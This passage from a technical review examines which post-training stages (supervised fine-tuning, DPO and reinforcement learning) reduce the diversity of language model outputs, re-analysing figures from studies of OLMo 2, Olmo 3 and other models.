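4. Multiply $a_{10}$ by a plausibility weight, $2^{-\bar h}$, which shrinks towards zero when the responses look like nonsense by themselves.

The score is therefore

$$D = 2^{-\bar h}\times a_{10}$$

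Suppose each response alone has a surprise of 1 bit per byte, which gives a weight of 0.5. If seeing the other nine responses doesn't reduce the surprise of the tenth, $a_{10}$ is also 1 and the score is 0.5. If it reduces the surprise to 0.1, the score is 0.05. The weight keeps noise from scoring high. Random characters stay very surprising however many examples the reader has seen, but they scored only 0.05 in Khoriaty and colleagues' tests because their weight was below 0.01.

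Surprise per byte tends to fall over the course of a long text, so Khoriaty and colleagues cut all 40 responses to a prompt to the same length. They dropped prompts where that length was under 50 bytes, which left 150 AlpacaEval prompts and 39 from NoveltyBench. These are the mean scores, with the losses worked out from them:

| Checkpoint | AlpacaEval score | Share of total loss | Share of input | NoveltyBench score | Share of total loss | Share of input |
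|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | | | 0.481 | | |
| SFT | 0.329 | 76.0% | 31.6% | 0.369 | 62.9% | 23.3% |
| DPO | 0.286 | 21.5% | 13.1% | 0.312 | 32.0% | 15.4% |
| RLVR | 0.281 | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.303 | 5.1% | 2.9% |

SFT removed the most diversity on both prompt sets, whether the loss is measured as a share of the total or of the diversity each stage started with. But on the Tülu 3 poems, the two stages removed similar shares of the diversity they started with.

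Before running the analysis, Khoriaty and colleagues registered predictions that the base model would score higher than the SFT model, the SFT model higher than the DPO model, and the base model higher than the final one. They tested each prediction with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two checkpoints prompt by prompt, and corrected for running three tests. They write that all three differences are significant on both prompt sets, but their results table lists a p-value of 1.0 for the drop from SFT to DPO on AlpacaEval, which would mean no evidence of a drop.

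The p-value is almost certainly wrong. The same row of the table gives an average drop of 0.044, or 0.675 standard deviations of the per-prompt differences. With 150 prompts, that puts the average about eight standard errors above zero. The test may have been one-sided and run in the wrong direction, which would give a value close to 1. On the full set of 300 prompts, without any cutting, Khoriaty and colleagues report p-values below $10^{-13}$ for all three differences. DPO therefore reduced diversity on AlpacaEval, but by much less than SFT. None of the registered tests compares the SFT drop with the DPO drop, so the conclusion that SFT removed more is based on the sizes of the drops.

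The sizes of the drops depend on how favourably the measure scores the base model. When responses have nothing in common, $a_{10}$ equals $\bar h$ and the score becomes $\bar h\,2^{-\bar h}$, which is 0.50 at 1 bit per byte but 0.35 at half a bit. A checkpoint could therefore lose almost a third of its score by writing more predictable sentences, even if its responses differed from each other as much as before. Khoriaty and colleagues consider this a strength, since they want a diversity score to reward text that is surprising in itself. They also found that the later checkpoints' responses were less surprising than the base model's from the second response onwards, when the reader had earlier responses to compare them with. They don't claim such a gap for the first response, which suggests that growing similarity between responses explains at least part of the drop.

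Incoherent text is a more serious problem. In a test on artificial examples with the same reader, a set that mixed coherent and scrambled responses scored 0.41, while a set with several kinds of coherent responses scored 0.19. A base model sampled at temperature 1 sometimes produces off-task text, and this measure may count some of it as diversity. DPO and SFT would lose the same number of points if the base model's true score were 0.372 on AlpacaEval and 0.426 on NoveltyBench. The first would require a large correction, but the second is only 11% below the measured score.

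Khoriaty and colleagues found that their scores correlated positively with EAD and embedding distance across prompts, so the decline isn't specific to the new measure, but this agreement doesn't confirm the exact shares. They also gave the base model plain prompts and the later checkpoints a chat template, which may account for some of the first drop. Their length rule removed 61 of the 100 NoveltyBench prompts, largely because the SFT model answered them so briefly. A model can most easily repeat itself word for word in short answers, so the results leave out many of the prompts on which collapse would be easiest to see.

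Even so, this is the most direct support for the SFT view from a complete checkpoint sequence, though Peeperkorn and colleagues attribute most of the narrowing in the same model to DPO.

### Why imitation narrows a model

SFT minimizes cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the model finds the example responses. Take one point in a response, and let $q(y)$ be the share of examples in which token $y$ comes next. If the model gives that token probability $p(y)$, the loss is

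$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y) = H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of the examples, which training can't change. The loss is lowest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when $p$ equals $q$. Training therefore moves the model towards the spread of its examples, whatever the base model's spread was. If 90% of the example answers to a certain kind of request open with the same phrase, the SFT model with the lowest possible loss opens with that phrase 90% of the time, even if the base model did so 5% of the time.

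The supervised fine-tuning loss has no term that keeps the model close to the base model, whereas the RLHF objective has one that keeps it close to its reference model. Fine-tuning preserves what the base model could do only because it starts from that model and the amount of training is limited. The training examples are also usually narrower than web text, because developers collect them to show one way of answering that is helpful, orderly and in the voice of an assistant.

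Varied examples would in principle keep the model varied, but a typical dataset has one response per prompt, so at each point the target distribution $q$ puts all its weight on a single token. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) gives the gradient for each token's raw score as $p(y)-q(y)$, where $p$ is the model's current distribution. A training step therefore raises the score of the token in the example and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability.

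Suppose the prompt is a request for an integer from 1 to 5, the model gives each number a probability of 20%, and the example answer is 3. One training step of size 1 on the raw scores raises the probability of 3 to about 40% and cuts each of the others to about 15%, although 1, 2, 4 and 5 were equally good answers. Examples with other numbers would push the probabilities back. If the data contain few of them, or if 3 is the most common answer, the model's distribution ends up narrower.

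Klypa and Cherednichenko propose two ways in which supervised fine-tuning reduces diversity. The first is neglect of rare patterns, in which the model learns what is common in the examples but not what is unusual, so its outputs become less varied than its training data. The second is forgetting, in which training gradually makes the model less likely to produce responses that the base model could give but that are absent from the examples.

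### Fine-tuning six models

Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with responses, for one pass through the data. They did no preference training afterwards, so any change from the starting model is due to SFT. Every model then wrote 10 responses of up to 64 tokens to each prompt, at temperature 1. The prompts came from two sets, Short Stories, which has the first four sentences of 100 stories for the model to finish, and Small Prompts, which has 129 short everyday requests.

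They scored the results with Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the responses to one prompt share. It runs from 0 to 100, and higher values mean *less* lexical diversity.

| Model | Short Stories: before | Short Stories: after SFT | Small Prompts: before | Small Prompts: after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 44.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 45.0 |
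| Pythia 12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 44.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 17.6 | 46.6 |

Overlap rose in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and on Small Prompts it more than tripled for four of the models. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the one exception, Qwen3 8B on Short Stories, to Qwen's earlier post-training, since the model kept attempting to reason step by step even without an instruction template. When they repeated the experiment with the highest-rated responses from UltraFeedback as the SFT data, overlap rose in all twelve comparisons, though only from 24.9 to 25.6 for Qwen3 on Short Stories.

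They trained with a memory-saving method that stores the model's weights in 4-bit form and updates only a small set of added weights. In a check on Llama 3.1 8B, overlap after SFT on Small Prompts was 52.7 without the 4-bit storage and 44.5 with it, so the 4-bit storage probably didn't exaggerate the effect.

One of their examples is close to the joke experiment of Zhang and colleagues. Of ten jokes that Mistral NeMo generated after SFT on Alpaca, three were the same joke about why scientists don't trust atoms, and four were about a chicken going to a séance. The model had had no preference training, but preferences may have come in through the data. The Alpaca responses were generated by text-davinci-003, the RLHF model in Conjecture's comparison, and the UltraFeedback responses were the best-rated ones for each prompt. These experiments are clear evidence that the SFT *stage* can remove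 a great deal of diversity, but weaker evidence that imitation would do so with examples that no preference had shaped.

Klypa and Cherednichenko looked for the causes by changing the loss while keeping the data the same. Focal loss, which is meant to counter the neglect of rare patterns, multiplies each token's loss by $(1-p)^{\gamma}$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives the correct token. With γ = 3, a token at 90% keeps a thousandth of its normal loss and a token at 10% keeps 73%, so training concentrates on what the model hasn't learned yet. GEM, a method from earlier work, is meant to counter forgetting. They prove that it amounts to training a sharpened copy of the model's distribution to match the examples, while the distribution that produces the responses stays flatter. Their own loss, TOFU, combines focal loss and GEM.

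On Small Prompts, the OLMo 2 13B model had an overlap score of 45.0 with ordinary cross-entropy, 29.0 with focal loss, 27.0 with GEM and 21.3 with TOFU, compared with 13.9 for the base model. The order was the same for most of the other models. The training examples can't be the only cause of the narrowing, because the same examples led to less than half as much overlap with TOFU as with cross-entropy.

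It is less certain that the two proposed causes are the right ones. Focal loss and GEM both make a model's predictions less confident in general, which would raise diversity even if neither neglect nor forgetting had occurred. For example, with GEM's sharpening exponent at 1/0.8, the setting Klypa and Cherednichenko chose for TOFU, a model that fits an 80/20 split in the data perfectly will produce a split of about 75/25. Separating the causes would require checking whether the responses that come back are unusual ones from the training examples or ones that only the base model used to give. Klypa and Cherednichenko made a small check of this kind on a single prompt, which asked for an integer from 1 to 5. TOFU put more probability on valid answers and less on invalid ones than cross-entropy did.

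Part of the base models' variety was probably poor text, since a judge model rated their story endings between 2.9 and 3.9 out of 5, against 3.7 to 4.8 for the ordinary SFT models. But on Short Stories, the TOFU version of OLMo 2 13B had slightly less overlap than its base model (11.9 against 12.3) and much better ratings (4.6 against 3.7). This shows that on this task a model can write well and keep the base model's variety in wording, so ordinary SFT lost variety that it could have kept. On Small Prompts, no method got OLMo 2 back to the base level of variety without ruining the text.

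### Better single answers, fewer different ones

In mathematics, a loss of diversity has a measurable cost. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability ρ on each attempt, then

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1-(1-\rho)^k$$

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, tracked this figure during SFT. They trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, for ten passes through 30,000 reworded mathematics problems, and estimated ρ from 100 attempts at each test problem. Pass@1 kept improving as training went on, while Pass@4 and Pass@32 peaked much earlier and then fell.

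Training can make a model better at single attempts and worse at groups of attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time. Its average Pass@1 is 50% and its average Pass@4 is about 94%. After further training, it always solves the first problem but solves the second only 10% of the time. Pass@1 rises to 55%, but Pass@4 falls to 67%, because extra attempts at the first problem add nothing and extra attempts at the second mostly repeat the same mistake.

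Dang and colleagues prove a general limit that has the same form:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Pass@}k]\le 1-\left(\left(\mathbb{E}[1-\rho]\right)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\rho)\right)^{k/2}$$

The limit rises when the average error falls, and it drops when there is a wider gap between problems the model always solves and problems it never solves. In measurements on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, SFT lowered the average error and pushed more and more problems toward being always solved or never solved.

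With longer training, Gemma gave fewer distinct final answers, used fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic steps, and wrote solutions that were closer in meaning to one another. By the end, it put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning for each problem.

Their explanation goes beyond the model matching the spread of its examples. A model with enough capacity can fit its training examples exactly, and from then on it can lower the loss only by becoming more confident. Earlier researchers had proved that when a straight boundary can separate two classes, a linear classifier's weights grow without limit during training and its predicted probabilities go to 0 or 1. Dang and colleagues trained such a classifier and saw Pass@k fall while Pass@1 rose, as in the language models. They suggest, but don't prove, that the same thing happens in SFT.

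If supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes most of the narrowing, the loss of diversity should depend on how long SFT lasts. The evidence fits this. Averaging the weights of the last SFT checkpoint with those of a checkpoint from the end of the first pass through the data almost completely restored Pass@k and also raised Pass@1. The accuracy gained in later training therefore didn't require the loss of diversity. Raising the sampling temperature of the ordinary SFT models never produced as high a Pass@k.

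Ten passes over a narrow set of problems is severe, however. When Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes on OpenThoughts, a set of 114,000 questions in mathematics, science and code with answers from DeepSeek-R1, Pass@16 and Pass@32 never fell, but rose more slowly than before. Their measurements also track changes during SFT, so they provide little evidence about how much diversity the first pass removes from a base model, and none about how SFT compares with preference training.

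Dang and colleagues analysed a simplified form of reinforcement learning with several equally good actions and one bad one. With a KL penalty, a basic algorithm reaches the same kind of optimum as RLHF, where equally good actions keep their original odds relative to each other. Without the penalty, it eventually settles on one of them. In this setting, if SFT has left two correct methods with odds of 95 to 5, reinforcement learning can preserve that imbalance or make it worse, but it won't correct it.

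Studies disagree about how often reinforcement learning reduces diversity. Dang and colleagues found that Pass@k at larger k could fall further during this stage. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared several RL-trained models with the models they started from and found no consistent fall in Pass@5 or Pass@10. Where those figures did drop, Pass@1 usually dropped too. This is evidence against a general collapse during reinforcement learning but not against a loss during SFT, because starting points such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had already been through supervised training on another model's reasoning. Olmo 3 Think was trained in the same way, and Karouzos and colleagues found a steep drop in diversity at its SFT stage.

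## The view that training data decides where the loss falls

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moves a model towards the spread of its examples, so it should remove more diversity when the examples are narrow than when they are varied. If so, neither SFT nor preference training has to be the main cause in general, and the largest loss occurs at whichever stage the developer introduces the narrowest data. Karouzos and colleagues argue this using Olmo 3, whose 7B base model Ettinger and colleagues trained into three kinds of finished model: Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. Wolfe points out in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that Think and Instruct went through much the same training pipeline with different data, which makes them a rough natural experiment.

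### Three lineages from one base model

Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Two other models wrote most of the responses in their SFT data. QwQ-32B wrote responses for mathematics, code and instructions with checkable constraints, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote those for chat and safety. Ettinger and colleagues also took some finished responses from existing collections. They dropped examples with incomplete reasoning, and in some parts of the set they kept only responses that passed an automatic check. About 62% of the examples come from collections that repeat a prompt up to 16 times with different responses. The preference pairs for the Think models compare a large Qwen 3 model's responses with those of a much smaller one.

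Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT data come from a wider range of sources and contain no reasoning traces. Their preference data add multi-turn conversations and pairs from a larger pool of models, and Ettinger and colleagues adjusted response lengths to encourage concise answers. The final reinforcement learning stage uses 171,950 prompts for Instruct and 104,869 for Think.

RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. There are seven at this size, and Karouzos and colleagues sampled all but the one called Mix. Four of the six were trained on one kind of data each: mathematics, code, instruction following or general data. The other two are later "3.1" versions of the mathematics and code models.

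### Losses by stage

Karouzos and colleagues sampled from 13 checkpoints: the base model, three each from Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models. They drew 16 responses per prompt at temperature 0.6 on 15 tasks and scored each set with mean pairwise embedding distance, the Vendi Score, EAD and logical diversity.

Three of the tasks involve summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) or news articles (CNN/DailyMail and XSum). GSM8K and two parts of the MATH collection contain math problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. In HumanEval and MBPP the model writes programs, and in CRUXEval it predicts a program's output. Alpaca contains general instructions, IFEval contains instructions with checkable constraints, and WritingPrompts contains prompts for stories. Karouzos and colleagues use PRISM and WildBench, which contain requests from real users, to study value-laden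 questions.

The table gives the change in mean pairwise distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score. The last column is the average for the six RL-Zero models.

| Task | Think SFT | Think DPO | Think RL | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO | Instruct RL | RL-Zero: diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | −53 | −2 | +1 | −24 | −19 | +1 | 93 |
| CNN/DailyMail | −70 | −8 | +11 | −20 | −53 | −1 | 71 |
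| XSum | −80 | −6 | +6 | −37 | −44 | 0 | 94 |
| HumanEval | −73 | −7 | +9 | −73 | −4 | 0 | 105 |
| MBPP | −72 | +1 | +1 | −62 | −13 | −2 | 94 |
| CRUXEval | −60 | −8 | +6 | −9 | −63 | −3 | 103 |
| GSM8K | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 | 95 |
| MATH (algebra) | −63 | +5 | +1 | −10 | −42 | −9 | 95 |
| MATH (geometry) | −46 | +3 | +4 | −9 | −42 | +2 | 92 |
| TruthfulQA | −66 | −13 | 0 | −8 | −48 | −12 | 99 |
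| Alpaca | −56 | −7 | +9 | −47 | −15 | −2 | 76 |
| IFEval | −45 | −7 | +9 | −51 | −5 | 0 | 92 |
| WritingPrompts | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 | 100 |
| PRISM | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 | 95 |
| WildBench | −52 | −2 | +6 | −61 | −2 | −1 | 89 |
| **Average** | **−62** | **−4** | **+4** | **−38** | **−23** | **−5** | **93** |

Think ended with 38% of the base model's diversity and Instruct with 34%. Nearly all of Think's loss occurred at SFT, while Instruct also lost a substantial amount at DPO. For Think, SFT removed between 45% and 80% on every task, and DPO never removed more than 13%.

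Instruct's losses vary much more by task. SFT removed 8% of the diversity on TruthfulQA and 73% on HumanEval, and DPO removed 63% on CRUXEval but raised diversity on GSM8K. SFT caused the larger loss on nine tasks, including stories, general instructions and both sets of user requests. DPO caused the larger loss on the other six (the two news sets, algebra, geometry, TruthfulQA and CRUXEval). Which stage seems responsible for Instruct's narrowing therefore depends on the tasks tested.

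Overlap between the training data and the test prompts doesn't explain the pattern. Karouzos and colleagues found that about 30% of the HumanEval text also appears in the Instruct SFT data, which might make answers to HumanEval more uniform. But XSum and PRISM have almost no overlap with the Think SFT data, and Think loses the most diversity during SFT on those two datasets.

### Less varied meaning, more varied wording

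The four measures don't all move together. These are the averages over tasks, worked out from the scores for each one (logical diversity leaves out the three code tasks):

| Checkpoint | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score | Lexical diversity (EAD) | Logical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.323 | 3.4 | 0.42 | 1.03 |
| Think SFT | 0.120 | 1.8 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Think DPO | 0.104 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
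| Think final | 0.117 | 1.8 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Instruct SFT | 0.190 | 2.3 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Instruct DPO | 0.119 | 1.8 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Instruct final | 0.107 | 1.7 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

The Vendi Score follows the pairwise distance because both use the same embeddings. Logical diversity falls only a little. Lexical diversity rises at SFT and again at DPO in both lineages.

The contrast is greatest on stories. Between the base model and Think SFT, the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.24, while EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.73. The trained model may be telling similar stories in different words, but the rise in EAD could also reflect repetition by the base model. EAD counts distinct word sequences across all 16 responses together, so a model that keeps repeating a phrase within one response gets a low score even if the 16 responses are about different things. The base model's score of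 0.23 means its responses contain less than a quarter of the distinct sequences expected from random draws, which suggests a lot of such repetition.

This would also explain why Klypa and Cherednichenko found the opposite trend, with SFT making wording less varied. Their measure compares each response with the others, so it doesn't penalize repetition inside a single response, and they cut responses off at 64 tokens. Even in Olmo 3, the final Think model has a lower EAD than the base model on XSum, GSM8K, algebra and both program-writing tasks.

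### The two-teacher explanation

Karouzos and colleagues explain the difference between Think and Instruct mainly by who wrote the SFT responses. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Two teachers wrote the Think responses, and the two come from related lines of models, so their answers cover a small part of what a base model could write.
2. SFT fits the model to that narrow mixture, and most of the semantic diversity disappears at once.
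3. DPO then finds little left to remove.
4. The Instruct SFT data come from more sources, so the Instruct model still has some variety when it reaches DPO, and DPO removes it.

They recommend that developers who value diversity train on several teachers with different training, rather than one or two. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, a separate paper, supports the second step, reporting that SFT biases models towards low-entropy fine-tuning data and away from the more varied pretraining distribution.

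The Think data is narrow in other ways besides having only two teachers. The teachers mostly covered different subjects, so a mathematics problem or a chat request usually had responses from only one of them. The filters also removed failed answers, which would make the remaining ones more alike regardless of which teacher wrote them. And nearly all of the responses follow the same plan, with long reasoning and then an answer. Any of these could cause a steep drop in diversity at SFT, even if the data had included a third teacher.

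The repeated prompts allow a small check on whether SFT narrows a model because each prompt has only one response. If it does, subjects with up to 16 responses per prompt should lose less diversity. Most of the examples with repeated prompts are mathematics, yet the SFT loss was 64% on GSM8K and 63% on algebra, close to the average for all tasks. Only geometry lost noticeably less, at 46%. Sixteen responses from the same teacher may not differ much, which would fit the argument about teachers.

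### The path the Instruct model took

Karouzos and colleagues describe Think and Instruct as parallel lineages, and calculate the loss at Instruct's SFT stage from the base model. But Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think SFT checkpoint, so the 38% loss is the combined result of two rounds of SFT, first on the Think data and then on the Instruct data. Along the path that training actually followed, the numbers are:

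| Stage | Change, as a share of base | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Base | | 100% |
| Think SFT | −62 | 38% |
| Instruct SFT | +24 | 62% |
| Instruct DPO | −23 | 39% |
| Instruct RL | −5 | 34% |

Instruct's own SFT stage raised diversity on 13 of the 15 tasks, all except IFEval and WildBench. Training with cross-entropy loss can do this because examples more varied than the model's own output push its diversity up.

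Karouzos and colleagues conclude that broader data "shifts the sharpest drop to DPO". On the 15-task average, this is true only if we count just the Instruct stages of the model's actual training path, where SFT adds 24 points and DPO removes 23. The largest drop on the whole path is 62 points, at Think SFT. In the figures they report, SFT also removes more than DPO, 38 points compared with 23.

DPO's loss is also no larger than SFT's as a share of the diversity entering each stage. SFT removed 38% of the base model's diversity, and DPO removed 23 of the remaining 62 points, or 37%. Calculating DPO's share for each task and then averaging gives about 32%.

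The corrected path is better evidence for the data view than the original comparison. Two consecutive SFT stages in the same model had opposite effects on diversity, so "SFT narrows models" can't be a complete account. But the corrected path weakens the evidence about broad data in particular. Nobody trained the Olmo 3 base model directly on the Instruct SFT data, so it is unclear how much diversity those data would have removed from a model that hadn't already lost some.

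Some of the recovered variety also consisted of poor text. A judge model picked the Instruct SFT model's CNN/DailyMail summaries over the reference summaries only 20% of the time, compared with 97% for Think SFT. DPO raised Instruct's rate to 95% on the same task while removing two-thirds of its remaining diversity.

### Answers without written reasoning

The Instruct data also leave out the reasoning that the Think data include. This output format might itself cause the narrowing, if a model that reasons first settles on one conclusion and then words its answers alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues had the three Think checkpoints answer without writing out their reasoning. Accuracy fell sharply, with the final Think model dropping from 93% to 75% on GSM8K and from 51% to 20% on geometry. They report that diversity didn't recover, and conclude that the narrowing is in the model's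 weights rather than the format.

The scores for each task support this for 12 of the 15 tasks taken together, but not for summarization:

| Mean pairwise distance | Summarization (3 tasks) | Other 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.361 | 0.313 |
| Think SFT, with reasoning | 0.114 | 0.122 |
| Think SFT, without reasoning | 0.248 | 0.121 |
| Instruct SFT | 0.258 | 0.173 |

Suppressing the reasoning more than doubled Think SFT's diversity on summarization, bringing it close to Instruct SFT's, but barely changed its average on the other 12 tasks. The final Think checkpoint's diversity also rose on summarization, from 0.115 to 0.237, while its average on the other tasks stayed at 0.118.

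Summarization accounts for about 40% of the diversity regained between Think SFT and Instruct SFT. Think SFT regained nearly as much on those tasks when it answered without reasoning, with no new training, so that part of the recovery may come from answering directly and not from more varied data. The rest is harder to explain by format, because on the other 12 tasks dropping the reasoning had no effect, while training on the Instruct data raised average diversity by about 42%.

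The summaries written without reasoning were also worse. For the final Think model, the share of its summaries that the judge preferred to the references fell from 98% to 50% on CNN/DailyMail and from 96% to 74% on XSum.

The test can show where the narrowing is stored but not what caused it. Narrow responses in the training data would leave a trace in the weights, but so would long training, a strict filter or the SFT loss itself.

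### Why DPO removed so little from Think

DPO reduced diversity by 4 points in Think and 23 in Instruct. Part of the difference is that Think had less diversity left before DPO, 38% of the base level against 62% for Instruct. But DPO also removed a smaller share of what was left, about 11% in Think against 37% in Instruct. At the Instruct rate, Think would have lost 14 points.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute this more to the state in which each model reached DPO than to the difference in preference data. They suggest that in a model that has already collapsed, the chosen and rejected responses are both close to what the model would write, so the training signal is weak. The DPO gradient doesn't obviously support that. Each pair pushes the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, with a weight of

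$$\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}\right)$$

When DPO begins, the model and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the weight is ½ for every pair, however narrow the model is. The responses are stored text from the two Qwen models and needn't resemble anything Think would write. DPO also clearly changed the model. Ettinger and colleagues report that it raised Think 7B's score from 67.8 to 75.1 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and from 69.6 to 74.6 on the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

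A simpler possibility is that diversity has a floor. Sixteen competent answers to the same question share a topic, which limits how different or similar their embeddings can be, and a model near the floor has little diversity left to lose. Karouzos and colleagues observe that both lineages end at a Vendi Score of about 2. They suggest that data composition affects when a model reaches the floor and how sharply its diversity drops, but not how low the floor is.

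The preference data could still be the reason, since the Instruct pairs encouraged brevity and the Think pairs didn't. Five tasks (HumanEval, IFEval, WritingPrompts, Alpaca and WildBench) allow a rough test, because the two lineages' diversity on them was within 25% of each other when DPO began. If the preference data made the difference, Instruct should have lost far more diversity than Think on these tasks too.

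| Tasks | Lineage | Distance before DPO | Distance after DPO | Share of input lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with similar starting diversity | Think | 0.168 | 0.145 | 14% |
| | Instruct | 0.172 | 0.143 | 17% |
| The other ten | Think | 0.096 | 0.083 | 13% |
| | Instruct | 0.199 | 0.106 | 46% |

On the five tasks, two different sets of preference pairs removed almost the same share of the diversity. The large gap appears only where the Instruct SFT model started with more diversity. This favours Karouzos and colleagues' claim that the earlier stage matters more, even if their account of the gradient is doubtful.

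DPO also took Instruct back to almost exactly the diversity of Think SFT, 0.119 against 0.120. The four tasks that gained the most at Instruct SFT (TruthfulQA, XSum, CNN/DailyMail and CRUXEval) also lost the most at DPO. Some of this could be chance, because an unusually high score at the Instruct SFT checkpoint would inflate both the gain before it and the loss after it. Still, a floor would produce a gain followed by an equal loss on the same tasks.

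Five tasks are too few to settle the question, and most are open-ended or code tasks, where brevity may matter less than in a news summary or a short factual answer. If the result holds up, training data would still determine how much diversity SFT removes, but DPO would remove much of what remained above the floor, whichever preference pairs it trained on.

### Reinforcement learning from the base model

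The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, ranging from 71% on CNN/DailyMail to 105% on HumanEval. They were trained without another model's responses and without SFT or DPO, so the result fits equally well with the idea that narrow examples cause the loss and the idea that SFT and DPO cause it.

These models may also have kept their diversity because training hardly changed them. The base model answered 56% of GSM8K problems correctly, and the RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time.

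On Alpaca, the general RL-Zero model's behaviour did change, and its responses became less varied. The judge preferred them to the base model's 77% of the time, and their mean pairwise distance was about half the base model's, 0.155 against 0.319. The Vendi Score fell only from 2.2 to 2.0, however, so the two measures give different estimates of how much variety was lost. The later code model's behaviour also changed, but its mean pairwise distance did not fall. Its accuracy on HumanEval rose to about 66%, from at most 18% for the base model, and its mean pairwise distance rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439, though this figure includes programs that failed.

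Karouzos and colleagues rank the rewards by how much diversity they preserve, with instruction following at the top (99%), mathematics next and code at the bottom (88%). Both ends of the ranking are fragile:

- The 99% for instruction following depends on CRUXEval, where the model's responses became twice as diverse as the base model's. Without that task the figure is 93%.
- The 88% belongs to the first code model. On the eight tasks outside reasoning and code, that model kept 85% of the base model's diversity, but the later code model kept 94%, the same as the two mathematics models.

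Two training runs on code therefore differ by more than code and mathematics do, which leaves little support for ranking the rewards.

In the full pipelines, reinforcement learning raised Think's diversity by 4 points and lowered Instruct's by 5. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that dropping the KL penalty lets a model return to responses that SFT and DPO had suppressed. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the penalty in both lineages, so its absence can't explain why diversity rose in one and fell in the other. About half of Instruct's drop comes from GSM8K, where DPO had raised diversity by 21 points and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37.

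### Temperature, scale and the missing experiment

The shared sampling settings lowered the base model's diversity somewhat. Its mean pairwise distance averaged 0.323 with those settings and 0.368 with its recommended ones (temperature 1.0, drawing only from the most probable tokens that together make up 70% of the probability).

Using the higher figure as the starting point increases the measured loss at SFT. Measured by average distance, the loss rises from 63% to 67% at Think SFT and from 41% to 48% at Instruct SFT, while the share of base diversity that Instruct's DPO removed falls from 22% to 19%. The choice of temperature therefore didn't create the drop at SFT, and if anything made it look smaller.

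All 13 checkpoints come from one developer and have 7 billion parameters. Olmo 3 also exists at 32 billion, and the diversity loss could be divided differently between stages at that size. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports that the loss of semantic diversity from SFT gets worse as models grow.

The most serious gap is that no comparison in the study changes only the data. The Think and Instruct SFT sets differ in who wrote the responses, which prompts they answer, how strictly the developers filtered them and whether they contain reasoning. The two stages also began from different checkpoints. Karouzos and colleagues write at one point that the location of the loss "co-varies with data composition", and at another that data composition determines it. Their measurements support the first claim, but supporting the second would require models trained from the same checkpoint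 on the same prompts, with only the number or variety of teachers changed.

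## Why studies of the same OLMo 2 checkpoints disagree

Two studies sampled the same four OLMo 2 7B checkpoints but disagree about where diversity is lost. Peeperkorn and colleagues attributed most of the loss to DPO, while Khoriaty and colleagues found that SFT removed about 3.5 times as much diversity as DPO on AlpacaEval and twice as much on NoveltyBench. Because the training data, objectives and training runs were identical, the disagreement must come from how the two groups prompted the models, sampled from them and scored the results.

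| | Peeperkorn and colleagues | Khoriaty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Stories from 53 Reddit premises | 200 AlpacaEval instructions, 100 NoveltyBench prompts |
| Prompt for the base model | Premise, a line introducing the story, and its opening | The bare prompt |
| Prompt for later checkpoints | Chat template, with a request for a story and the same opening | Chat template |
| Human story openings | First 20 tokens of a different human story each time | None |
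| Responses per prompt | 50 | 10 |
| Maximum length | 500 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Length matching | Only the shared limit | All responses to a prompt cut to the same length in bytes |
| Sampling | Temperature 1, unlikely tokens excluded | Temperature 1, all tokens allowed |
| Per-prompt measures | Vendi Scores, truncated entropy | Surprise-based score, checked against EAD and embedding distance |
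| Across-prompt measures | Recall, Precision and MAUVE, against 2,650 human stories | None |
| Stage with the larger loss | DPO, on Recall and MAUVE | SFT |

### Differences that are unlikely to reverse the ranking

Both groups used a plain prompt for the base checkpoint and a chat template for the SFT checkpoint. This change may be part of the reason Khoriaty and colleagues measured such a large drop at SFT, but it can't explain why Peeperkorn and colleagues didn't measure one as large.

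The number of responses is also unlikely to explain the disagreement. Each group drew the same number from every checkpoint, so using 10 or 50 mainly affects the scale and noise of the scores.

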